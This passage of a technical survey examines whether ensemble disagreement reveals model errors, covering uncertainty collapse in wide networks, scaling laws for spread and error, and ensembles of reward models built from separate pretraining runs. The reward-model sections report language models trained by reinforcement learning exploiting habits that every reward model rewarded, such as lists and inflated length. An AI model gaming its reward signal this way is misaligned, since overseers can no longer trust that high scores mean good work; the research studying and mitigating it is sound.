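This is reasonable evidence that disagreement can contain information that one model's confidence lacks. But the entropy came from a single member, not a model with the whole ensemble's budget, so the result doesn't settle whether a larger model could supply that information. Like the oracle in Gleave and Irving's test, the stronger model may share some of the ensemble's mistakes.

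### Why wide networks disagree less

If one large model acts like an ensemble, the predictions of several large models may differ little. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

He starts with actual ensembles of ensembles. Suppose that someone trains 24 networks, divides them into groups, averages the predictions within each group and measures how much the groups disagree. If the networks are independent samples from the same training procedure, the averages of groups of M networks vary only 1/M as much as single networks do. The rest of the disagreement is now inside the groups:

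total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

The 24 networks give the same pooled prediction however they are grouped, so grouping them adds no information. But someone who looks only at the groups' predictions would think that the ensemble's uncertainty had fallen.

Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on photographs of house numbers fell toward zero. Disagreement also became slightly less useful for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. He saw the same loss of disagreement when fitting a curve to four points, even far from those points, and with random forests, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

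He hypothesizes that something similar happens inside a wide network, where each layer adds up the outputs of many units and might average out their differences. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and made their hidden layers wider. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the networks disagreed less on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits, pictures of clothing and house numbers.

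Yet disagreement became a slightly better way to distinguish clothing from digits. It had fallen on both kinds of image but still tended to be higher on clothing. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath had found that detection got significantly worse in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, so this ranking doesn't always hold. Even when it does, a disagreement threshold chosen with narrow networks would flag too few inputs with wide ones.

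Kirsch also connects his hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks, which, under certain conditions, all learn the same function regardless of their starting weights. He calls this connection speculative. Such networks train much like the linear model of fine-tuning described earlier, in which members with the same features still disagreed if they started from different weights. Their disagreement should therefore vanish completely only if they also make the same predictions before training, for example if their initial outputs are all zero.

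### Taking a large network apart

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it might be possible to extract it. Kirsch took one of the widest MNIST networks and trained ten masks, each of which kept some rows and columns of the weight matrices and removed the rest. The weights themselves didn't change. Training favored masks that differed from each other but still gave a low loss on the training images.

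The ten extracted sub-networks disagreed with each other nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, the ensemble's total uncertainty separated digits from clothing less well than the original single network's uncertainty did.

This result doesn't show that the wide network had been working as an ensemble, because the training selected for masks that differed. A large network that does nothing like ensembling may still contain ten different sub-networks. Kirsch says only that the result is consistent with his hypothesis.

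He also tried a method that requires no training. Many image classifiers divide a picture into a grid of regions and average the regions' features before choosing a class. Without the averaging, each region produces its own prediction, up to 49 from one ResNet. One can then use the disagreement among these predictions to set aside uncertain images.

On new photographs of the ImageNet classes, this gave better accuracy on the remaining images than the original ResNets' entropy did, but worse calibration. After the researcher rescaled the models' probabilities to improve calibration, the advantage remained only among the least uncertain images. Predictions for different regions of a photograph may also differ for reasons unrelated to a lack of knowledge. They should differ, for example, if one region shows a dog and another only grass.

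### Disagreement shrinks more slowly than error

Larger models disagree less with each other, but they also make smaller errors. Whether the lower disagreement is a problem depends on how fast disagreement and error each fall as models grow.

*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that uncertainty follows power laws, mainly as training data grows. The rate depends on the training settings and the method of estimating uncertainty, but the general pattern holds for all of them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that these laws describe only the part of epistemic uncertainty that shows up as disagreement. They also note that the amount of data made little difference in that study's experiments with fine-tuned language models. In their own small models, spread changed little once training passed about 25 bytes per parameter.

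They therefore concentrated on model size. For a model with N parameters, they found approximately

spread ∝ N^(−γ)

remaining error ∝ N^(−β)

where the remaining error is the invisible part, which ensembling cannot remove. For the DataDecide models trained on C4, a collection of cleaned web text, γ is 0.162 and β is 0.240. Making these models ten times larger multiplies the spread by 10^(−0.162), or 0.69, and the remaining error by 10^(−0.240), or 0.58. The spread falls by 31% and the remaining error by 42%.

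The remaining error fell faster in every family:

| Family | Fall in spread with ten times the parameters | Fall in remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 37% | 48% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% |
| The researchers' own small models | 17% | 32% |

Dolma is a mixture of web text, books, code and other sources.

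So Kirsch is right that larger models disagree less, but the disagreement accounts for a slowly growing share of their error. If the share starts at 10%, a tenfold increase in size raises it to only 11.7% at the DataDecide rates for C4. When the researchers extended their fits to a trillion parameters, their central estimates of the share were between 13% and 33%, depending on the family. Even at that size, most of the error would not show up as disagreement between the ensemble's members.

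These figures come mostly from separately pretrained models, the favorable case. Models that share most of their training would have less spread, as the experiments with late copies showed.

As models grow, a larger share of the remaining disagreement is on difficult text. The researchers sorted tokens into six groups by the entropy of one fixed model's predictions, then followed each group as Pythia models grew. Disagreement fell quickly on low-entropy tokens and slowly on high-entropy ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use disagreement to find mistakes, although some high-entropy tokens are hard only because the text could reasonably continue in many ways.

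### The unknown irreducible loss

The visible share depends on how much of a language model's loss comes from real randomness in text, which no one knows. The researchers' best estimate of this irreducible loss is 0.317 natural-log units per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any model they tested achieved, since the irreducible loss can't be higher than that.

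The table uses their measurements to calculate the visible share for two sizes of DataDecide model trained on C4.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Visible share at 76 million parameters | Visible share at 1.28 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.260 | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.317 | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| 0.334 | 9.5% | 11.8% |

At the low end of the plausible range, the share barely grows. In the unrealistic case where text contained no randomness, the share would shrink. The table shows why one shouldn't rely on the exact rate of growth.

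Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the visible share by comparing each context's predictions with those of a stronger model, so they didn't have to choose a single value for the irreducible loss. The share again rose with size overall in all five families they tested this way, but its level depended on which stronger model they used.

### When should an ensemble beat one larger model?

The two rates lead to a prediction about how to spend a fixed budget. Compare two pooled models of N parameters with one model of 2N parameters, all trained on the same data. Write the loss of a single model as a constant plus A·N^(−η), and the spread of an unlimited ensemble as c·N^(−γ). Two members provide half of that spread, so the pair wins if

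(c/2)·N^(−γ) > A(1 − 2^(−η))·N^(−η)

The left side is the gain from pooling and the right side is the gain from doubling the model. If η is greater than γ, as in the fits to these models, the right side shrinks faster as N grows. Beyond some size, two models should therefore be better than one twice as large:

N* = [2A(1 − 2^(−η))/c]^(1/(η − γ))

This crossover point is very uncertain because the difference between the exponents is small. Suppose the difference is 0.08 and that doubling a model of one billion parameters helps twice as much as pooling two of them. The crossover is then at 2^12.5 billion parameters, or about 5.8 trillion. If doubling instead helps three times as much, the crossover is above 900 trillion.

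The actual estimates vary just as widely. For Pythia, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the crossover between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member, a range that reflects only uncertainty in the irreducible loss. For the DataDecide models trained on C4, they estimate 20 billion to 750 billion parameters per member. In that estimate, they give the ensemble and the larger model the same total training compute and let the larger model use more data.

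Most of the measured ensembles had not reached the crossover, so their loss was still higher than that of a larger model with the same budget. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew. One DataDecide pair, with 371 million parameters in each model, had a pooled loss of 0.5594, lower than the 0.5650 of a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. A 598-million-parameter model trained on more data, with about the same training compute as the pair, also reached 0.5594. These models may not have been at their best, because the researchers had to use checkpoints from different stages of training.

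Ensembles did better on specialized text: chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas written as strings, and formal mathematical proofs. Spread was sometimes several times higher on this text than on web text, and many ensembles beat single models with the same budget. Some of this text may have been in the models' training data, so it may not all be unfamiliar.

Still, this result fits poorly with what Abe and colleagues found for images. If an ensemble loses to a larger model on ordinary web text but beats it on chess games, it does better under distribution shift than its ordinary performance would suggest. The two studies differ in tasks and measures, so they may not really conflict, but the apparent conflict is a reason not to assume that the image results hold for language models.

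### When training data are limited

The case for ensembles is stronger when there is too little data to make good use of a larger model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* studies how to train language models on only 200 million tokens when compute is unlimited. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted. Raising weight decay to as much as about 30 times the usual amount fixed this, and loss then fell steadily as model size increased.

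The researchers extended the trends to estimate the lowest loss that each approach could reach:

| Approach | Estimated limit of the loss |
| --- | --- |
| One ever-larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with training settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ever more models that also keep growing | 3.17 |

The limits are extrapolations, but an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already had a loss below 3.43. Here too, ensembling was better only when the members were large enough, since ensembles of models half that size did not beat the single-model limit even with unlimited members.

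Large ensembles performed best when their members were trained with more passes through the data and less weight decay, even though this made each member overfit more and perform worse on its own. The study's proposed explanation, based on earlier theory, is that the data may contain several features that are each enough for most predictions. A single model tends to learn only some of these features, while separately trained models can learn different ones.

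A single small model could still achieve most of this improvement. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly on the data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and took an eighth of the compute to run. But a developer who replaced the ensemble with it could no longer compare members' predictions to see where they disagree.

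In one experiment, the researchers started from a shared checkpoint, the open 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2, and continued training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One resulting model averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks. Ensembles of two, four and eight such models averaged 38.8%, 40.4% and 40.6%. A single model trained with standard settings on all 73 billion available tokens scored 39.2%.

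Models from one checkpoint can therefore still gain a lot from pooling, at least after billions of tokens of further training. However, they were compared with a model that had more data, not a larger one.

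## Do separate pretraining runs restore useful disagreement?

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared checkpoint makes reward models too alike. Reward models from separate pretraining runs disagreed more, and pooling these models usually gave better results, though often by only a few percentage points. But models from every run gave high scores to some bad habits in the responses.

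### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The researchers pretrained T5, a type of language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The random seed determined both the starting weights and the sample of web text, since no run was long enough to cover the whole collection. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks:

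- TL;DR: score summaries of Reddit posts.
- Helpfulness: score a digital assistant's replies.
- Factuality: judge whether a summary is consistent with its source text.

The first two tasks used human comparisons.

The 25 models for each task were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. A developer who ran only this test would have little reason to expect the models to behave differently from one another.

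### What models from the same checkpoint miss

In the central test, a language model wrote many responses to each prompt, and one reward model picked the response it scored highest. Other reward models then scored that response.

Such a pick tends to be overrated, so a model without the same error should score it lower. The table shows the average scores for the best of 64 responses on TL;DR and the best of 32 on Helpfulness.

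| Task | Parameters | Score from the model that picked | Others from the same checkpoint | Models from other checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR | 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| TL;DR | 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

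With only one response to pick from, the three averages were equal, so the gaps come from the picking.

A small extension of the shared-error model helps to interpret the table. Split each model's error into three parts:

e = c + p + f

Here c is common to all the models, p is common to models from the same checkpoint, and f comes from one fine-tuning run. Comparing the scores of two models from the same checkpoint can therefore reveal only f. Comparing models from different checkpoints can also reveal p, but not c, because all the models share it.

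For the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, comparison with models from other pretrained checkpoints revealed an overestimate of 0.53. Comparison with models from the same checkpoint revealed only 0.25 of this (47%), and the remaining 0.28 came from pretraining.

The gap between the last two columns remains in larger models, as Eisenstein and colleagues emphasize, but on Helpfulness it narrowed from 0.23 to 0.13 as the models grew. On TL;DR it showed no clear trend.

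The researchers also measured how often two reward models picked different responses. When choosing between two responses, 3-billion-parameter models from different checkpoints disagreed on 22% of TL;DR prompts, compared with 14% for models from the same checkpoint. Models from the same checkpoint thus disagreed 64% as often on TL;DR, and 74% as often on Helpfulness. At 220 million parameters, these figures were lower, at 51% for TL;DR and 59% for Helpfulness.

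Ravanbakhsh and colleagues saw a similar trend in their late copies, which kept more of their spread as model size increased. If the trend continues, separate pretraining will restore less disagreement in large models, because sharing a checkpoint will have removed less of it. The trend is tentative, though, with only five checkpoints per size.

### What pooling gained

The next experiment used ensembles of five to pick the best response. The researchers then used a larger T5 reward model to compare each pick with an ordinary response from the same language model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the picked response won when the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

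| Task | Parameters | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
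| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The pretrain ensemble won in every row, by 1.1 to 3.6 points over the fine-tune ensemble.

The three-part error model roughly predicts these differences. Averaging five members from one checkpoint shrinks only f, while averaging five from separate checkpoints shrinks both p and f. Whatever share of the visible overestimate comes from f, a fine-tune ensemble should therefore achieve about that share of the pretrain ensemble's gain. The next table shows both shares, calculated from the published results, with the gain measured by the larger model's average reward.

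| Task | Parameters | Share of visible overestimate from fine-tuning | Share of gain kept by the fine-tune ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR | 220 million | 27% | 21% |
| TL;DR | 770 million | 29% | 23% |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 47% | 45% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 36% | 38% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 48% | 41% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 59% | 60% |

The two shares differ by at most seven points in every row, which suggests that most of the gain comes from averaging out errors specific to one pretraining or fine-tuning run. If so, a developer with only two checkpoints could use the scoring test to estimate how much a full pretrain ensemble would add before paying to train one.

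Ensembles from separate runs can also be roughly compared with larger single models. Five 220-million-parameter models did worse than one 770-million-parameter model on both tasks. But five 770-million-parameter models nearly matched one 3-billion-parameter model on TL;DR (85.0% against 85.3%) and did better on Helpfulness (79.2% against 77.9%), though the ensemble had about 28% more parameters in total. As with the language models in the previous section, ensembles did better relative to a larger single model when their members were larger.

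The larger T5 model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. The researchers therefore used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those comparisons, to repeat the evaluation of the 3-billion-parameter reward models. The pretrain ensemble was again significantly better than the fine-tune ensemble on TL;DR, but the difference on Helpfulness was not significant. Single reward models did significantly worse on both tasks.

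### Training a language model against the ensemble

Reinforcement learning can move a language model much further from its original behavior than picking among its responses can. A penalty limits how far it moves. Each column in the table below gives the final quality on TL;DR, as scored by the larger T5 model, for one strength of the penalty. The reward models had 770 million parameters, and the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

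| Source of the reward | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered quality with a single reward model or a fine-tune ensemble, which is a sign of overoptimization. With the pretrain ensemble, quality kept rising.

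The pretrain ensemble's advantage depended on the size of the reward models. With 220-million-parameter models, even the pretrain ensemble led to lower quality at the weakest penalty. With 3-billion-parameter models, the two ensembles scored almost the same at that penalty (2.37 and 2.36), and both scored far above a single model (1.73). Using the median instead of the average gave the pretrain ensemble a clearer lead, 2.43 to 2.21.

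PaLM 2's ratings were less favorable to reinforcement learning than the larger T5 model's, with more cases in which responses got worse as the language model moved further from its starting point. One would expect this if the T5 judge shared part of c with the reward models. Coste and colleagues' results may be somewhat optimistic for a similar reason, since their artificial judge had also labeled the training data.

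On the factuality task, ensembles helped only a little, and those built from separate pretraining runs barely differed from those fine-tuned from one checkpoint. The researchers suspect that all the reward models favored very short summaries, which contain few claims that could be wrong. If reward models from every pretraining run share this preference, combining them can't remove it.

### Habits that every run rewarded

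To look for shared errors, Eisenstein and colleagues compared responses before and after reinforcement learning with pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter models. They identified five habits that the ensembles failed to prevent:

- Replies on Helpfulness turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the human comparisons were lists, but after training about 50% were.
- TL;DR summaries doubled in length.
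- The longest passage that a TL;DR summary had in common with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries on the factuality task became much shorter.
- Those summaries also contained fewer numbers.

In TL;DR, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer and contained slightly more copying, so the reward models learned a real but weak preference, which training then exaggerated. Lists are harder to explain this way because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies.

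The members may not have agreed completely about lists. Only three of the five led to lists in about 50% of outputs when used alone. The analysis covered ensembles that averaged their members' scores, and an average can favor lists even if two members do not. A more cautious rule might have worked better for lists. It seems less likely to help with length, since summaries grew much longer with every member.

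The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data but underestimate it far from that boundary. Reinforcement learning can move responses into regions where all members extrapolate the same trend.

Suppose the summaries in the human comparisons are 20 to 40 words long and people prefer the longer ones. Three reward models learn to add 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 points for each word beyond 20. But beyond 40 words, extra words make a summary worse.

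| Length in words | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 120 | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Disagreement is five times as large at 120 words as at 40, so it indicates that the longer summary is unusual. But the average score is also five times as large, and subtracting the standard deviation removes only a tenth of that average at any length. A language model trained on this cautious score would still learn to write longer summaries.

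Separate pretraining runs may not help with this kind of error. In the linear model of fine-tuning, members disagree in directions that the training data did not cover. The data did cover length, so every member learns nearly the same slope for it, but the data don't extend to the point where that trend ends.

Searching through more responses makes shared errors more costly. If errors have thin enough tails, as normally distributed errors do, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overestimate of the best of K responses is at most

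√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the pooled error. The formula leaves aside any error that affects all responses to a prompt equally. In the shared-error model with r = 0.5, going from five members to an unlimited number lowers this limit by only 9%. Going from 64 responses to 4,096 raises it by 41%.

Choosing evaluators from different developers may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the average reward from four such evaluators kept rising while accuracy on math problems fell.

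### Does the restored disagreement point to errors?

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often reward models agreed and how good the final responses were. They did not test whether an ensemble disagrees most on the inputs where its error is largest. Their results therefore do not show whether a pretrain ensemble would improve on the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found.

The pooling rules give a little indirect evidence. If disagreement were a good warning of bad responses, subtracting the standard deviation from the average score should improve the picks. For the 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensemble, this subtraction lowered the win rate from 90.0% to 89.5% on TL;DR and from 81.6% to 79.7% on Helpfulness. At the smallest size, it raised the TL;DR win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

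So most of the benefit of separate pretraining seems to have come from averaging, which doesn't require measuring disagreement. This is only weak evidence that disagreement is a poor warning sign, because the rule also penalizes good but unusual responses and might have worked better with a smaller multiple of the standard deviation.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token predictions of five separately pretrained Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models ended up agreeing closely on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They disagreed much more on rare words, and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The disagreement on rare words looks useful, because a model has had fewer chances to learn them.

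But grouping tokens by surprisal, the negative log of the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, produced a less encouraging pattern. The runs agreed strongly on the most predictable tokens. From 1 bit of surprisal (a probability of 50%) to more than 8 bits (below 0.4%), disagreement was fairly similar. Disagreement therefore separated very easy tokens from the rest but did little to rank the rest by surprisal. Surprisal also includes real randomness in text, so this is not a direct test of error.

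Some disagreement between pretraining runs comes from a failed run rather than a difficult input. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs at each of the same five sizes. At 410 million parameters, the loss jumped during two of the ten runs, and both finished with unusually low accuracy. As with unstable fine-tuning runs, a developer should check each member's accuracy before interpreting the disagreement.

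The runs also disagreed often on ordinary tasks. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of finished models had a kappa of about 0.5. If there are four answers and chance agreement is 25%, two models with that kappa give the same answer about 62.5% of the time. These small models still made many mistakes, so larger models would probably agree more.

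### When independent networks still agree

Even networks with no shared training can make nearly the same predictions. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found this in graph neural networks, which work with linked items such as the atoms in a molecule or the points on a road network. Each layer updates an item's features using those of its neighbors. The ensemble members were not pretrained, and each started from its own random weights.

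On classification tasks, an ensemble of five networks assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct labels than a single network did. On regression tasks, the gain in likelihood was usually about 5%. Earlier studies of image networks reported gains of about 20% on both kinds of task.

Even this small gain came mostly from better average predictions. The researchers replaced the ensemble's total variance with the variance predicted by one randomly chosen member, which removed the members' disagreement from the uncertainty estimate. The score hardly changed on two of the three data sets where they tried this.

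Agreement among the networks is harmful only when they are wrong, so the researchers tested them under distribution shift, training on items with loosely connected neighbors and testing on items with tightly connected ones. For one data set, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, yet its gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3%. On a map of traffic speeds, the ensemble had a log loss of 2.39, worse than the 1.37 from always predicting the overall average and variance.

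The members predicted almost the same things even though they were far apart in weight space. Averaging their weights generally produced a network that was worse than a typical member, a sign of barriers between them. This is the reverse of the case described in an earlier section, where diverse networks shared a single basin.

The researchers trace the agreement to the way neighbors influence each other. They define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the two linked items. If every member fits the labeled items exactly, then

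total variance among members ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ

Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, E_min is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the labels, and λ is larger when the unlabeled items are better connected to the labeled ones.

If one unlabeled item is linked to two labeled items with values 0 and 2, the smoothest prediction for it is 1, with energy 1² + 1² = 2. Here λ is 2, so if the average energy is at most 2.5, the variance is at most (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25. Networks strongly biased toward smooth predictions can disagree only a little, whichever checkpoints they started from.

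The bound is only a partial explanation, because it applies to predictions about individual items and leaves out the details of training. A Bayesian version of the same type of network had a lower log loss (1.32) on the traffic map, so smoothing does not rule out useful uncertainty.

Language models don't smooth their predictions over a fixed graph, so these numbers shouldn't apply to them. But in this study, the architecture itself clearly pushes separate runs toward one function. Changing only the seed may not remove errors that come from the architecture or the data.

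### What repeated pretraining costs

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) estimates that pretraining BERT once takes 1,728 chip-hours, or 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Five runs would take 8,640 chip-hours.

*Pythia* (2023) estimates that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in compute, or roughly $400,000 per seed, for its models of up to 12 billion parameters. The team had considered releasing several runs per size but released one run of each model instead.

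Single pretraining runs are still common. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) mainly uses one run per setting because compute was limited, and adds seeds only for its most important setting at 3 billion parameters. In that paper, three baseline runs had average benchmark scores within 0.5 points of each other, but runs with similar averages can still make different mistakes.

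Most people who want a pretrain ensemble therefore depend on checkpoints that someone else has released. The main public collections are small:

| Collection | Separate runs | Sizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MultiBERTs | 25 | One size of BERT |
| T5 checkpoints from Eisenstein and colleagues | 5 per size | 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters |
| PolyPythias | 10 per size | Five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters |
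| DataDecide | Several per size | Up to about 1 billion parameters |

Other researchers could use the T5 checkpoints to repeat Gleave and Irving's correlation test on pretrain ensembles without pretraining new models. Testing larger models is harder. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, each trained from a different random start on 210 billion tokens, but its creators have not released the weights. It appears that no one has published a replication of the reward-model comparison above 3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the benefit of separate pretraining keeps shrinking as models grow.

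## Do different training data and architectures lead to different errors?

Reward models from separate pretraining runs still rewarded some of the same bad habits. Those runs shared an architecture and a source of text, so ensemble members may need to differ in more than their random seeds. In image classification, models trained on different data for a different objective make noticeably different mistakes. But language models from different companies give the same wrong answers much more often than chance predicts. This tendency seems strongest among the most accurate models, although flawed test questions could explain part of that.

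### Choosing members from a varied pool

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, built ensembles for 19 image tasks with only 1,000 labeled images each. They chose the members from a pool of pretrained ResNets:

- 15 generalists, trained from different random starts on all of JFT-300M, a very large collection of labeled images.
- 244 experts, each specialized in one branch of JFT's tree of categories.
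- 50 experts specialized in branches of ImageNet-21k, a smaller collection.

The experts were less independent than you would expect from their number, because most of them started as a generalist and were then trained for two more epochs on one branch.

Fine-tuning the whole pool for every task would have been expensive, so they selected members in three steps:

1. They predicted each image's label from the other labeled images closest to it in a model's features, which requires no training. They kept the 15 models that did this most accurately.
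2. They fine-tuned each of the 15 with four combinations of learning rate and training length.
3. They added members to the ensemble one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the ensemble's log loss on 200 held-out images.

The table gives average accuracy over the 19 tasks for models pretrained on JFT.

| Source of variety | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None (one fine-tuned network) | 70.6 |
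| One checkpoint, different fine-tuning seeds | 74.9 |
| One checkpoint, different training settings | 75.6 |
| Generalists with different pretraining seeds | 76.5 |
| Experts | 76.4 |
| Generalists and experts together | 76.8 |

Varying the pretraining worked better than varying the fine-tuning, but experts pretrained on specialized data did no better on average than generalists that differed only in their seeds. The experts did better on ordinary photographs (82.2% against 81.3%) and worse on tasks such as counting objects or judging distances (66.8% against 67.7%). Specialized data seems to help mainly when some of it resembles the task.

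The researchers also fine-tuned ensembles on ImageNet and tested them on shifted data, including corrupted images, drawings and video frames. The ensemble of experts was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on the shifted data than one made from a single generalist with varied training settings, but only slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Because most of the experts started from a generalist, this suggests that training on different data can help even when models share a starting point. The experiment measured accuracy, though, so it doesn't show whether the experts disagreed on the images they got wrong.

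Ensembles of varied pretrained models chosen at random did worse on all three groups of tasks than ensembles of models selected for the task. When Mustafa and colleagues selected from about 2,000 models of several sizes, trained on several datasets, they found no clear relationship between the number of model types in an ensemble and its accuracy.

### From a new seed to a new objective

Finding out which differences matter requires models that are about equally accurate. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) collected 82 image models and limited their main comparison to those with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet. They paired each model with the same ResNet-50, averaged the two models' outputs, and counted the test images that exactly one of the two classified correctly.

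| Partner | What differs from the ResNet-50 | Only one is right (%) | Accuracy of the pair (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another ResNet-50 | Random start | 8.5 | 77.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4 | 78.7 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | Architecture | 14.7 | 78.9 |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8 | 78.4 |
| CLIP-S | Objective and pretraining data | 16.9 | 80.4 |
| ALIGN | Objective and data, with no training on ImageNet labels | 23.0 | 83.4 |

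ALIGN, like CLIP, learns to match images with text. It was no more accurate than the ResNet-50, yet pairing the two raised accuracy by about seven points, compared with about one point from pairing the ResNet-50 with a second ResNet-50.

If two models with 76% accuracy made independent errors, exactly one of them would be right on about 36% of images (2 × 0.76 × 0.24). The actual rate was less than a quarter of that for the pair with different seeds, and a little under two-thirds of it for the pair with ALIGN. Both models were wrong on about one in five images in the pair with different seeds, and on about one in eight in the pair with ALIGN.

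Averaging also worked better for the more varied pairs when only one model was right. It gave the right answer about 60% of the time for the pair with different seeds and more than 80% of the time for the pair with ALIGN. Models trained in different ways tended to be more confident on the images they alone got right. For example, CLIP-S did better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature.

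These results can't separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, because CLIP and ALIGN changed both. But one transformer, ViT-S/16, was trained on the larger ImageNet-21k with an ordinary classification objective. On 12.5% of images, either ViT-S/16 or the model it was compared with was right, but not both, which is within the range for a change of architecture alone. Adding more images of a similar kind therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make errors differ more than a change of architecture does.

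Training on the same labels may also make models' mistakes more similar. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested ALIGN and a larger version of CLIP without any ImageNet labels, and again with an output layer trained on them. The output layer lowered the ratio between the share of images that only one model got right and the share expected from independent errors. This ratio fell from 63% to 53% for ALIGN and from 59% to 52% for CLIP. The output layer also made both models much more accurate, so their remaining errors may be on images that are hard for any model. Still, this is a reason for caution about ensembles whose members start from different checkpoints but are fine-tuned on the same data.

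### Language models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It uses results from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random wrong answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
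| Helm | 71 | 60 | 33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42 | 13 |

Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which makes agreement by chance less likely.

A regression then estimated how features of the models affect agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 5. On Helm, sharing a developer added 2 points, while the same increase in accuracy added about 14. Accurate models therefore tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

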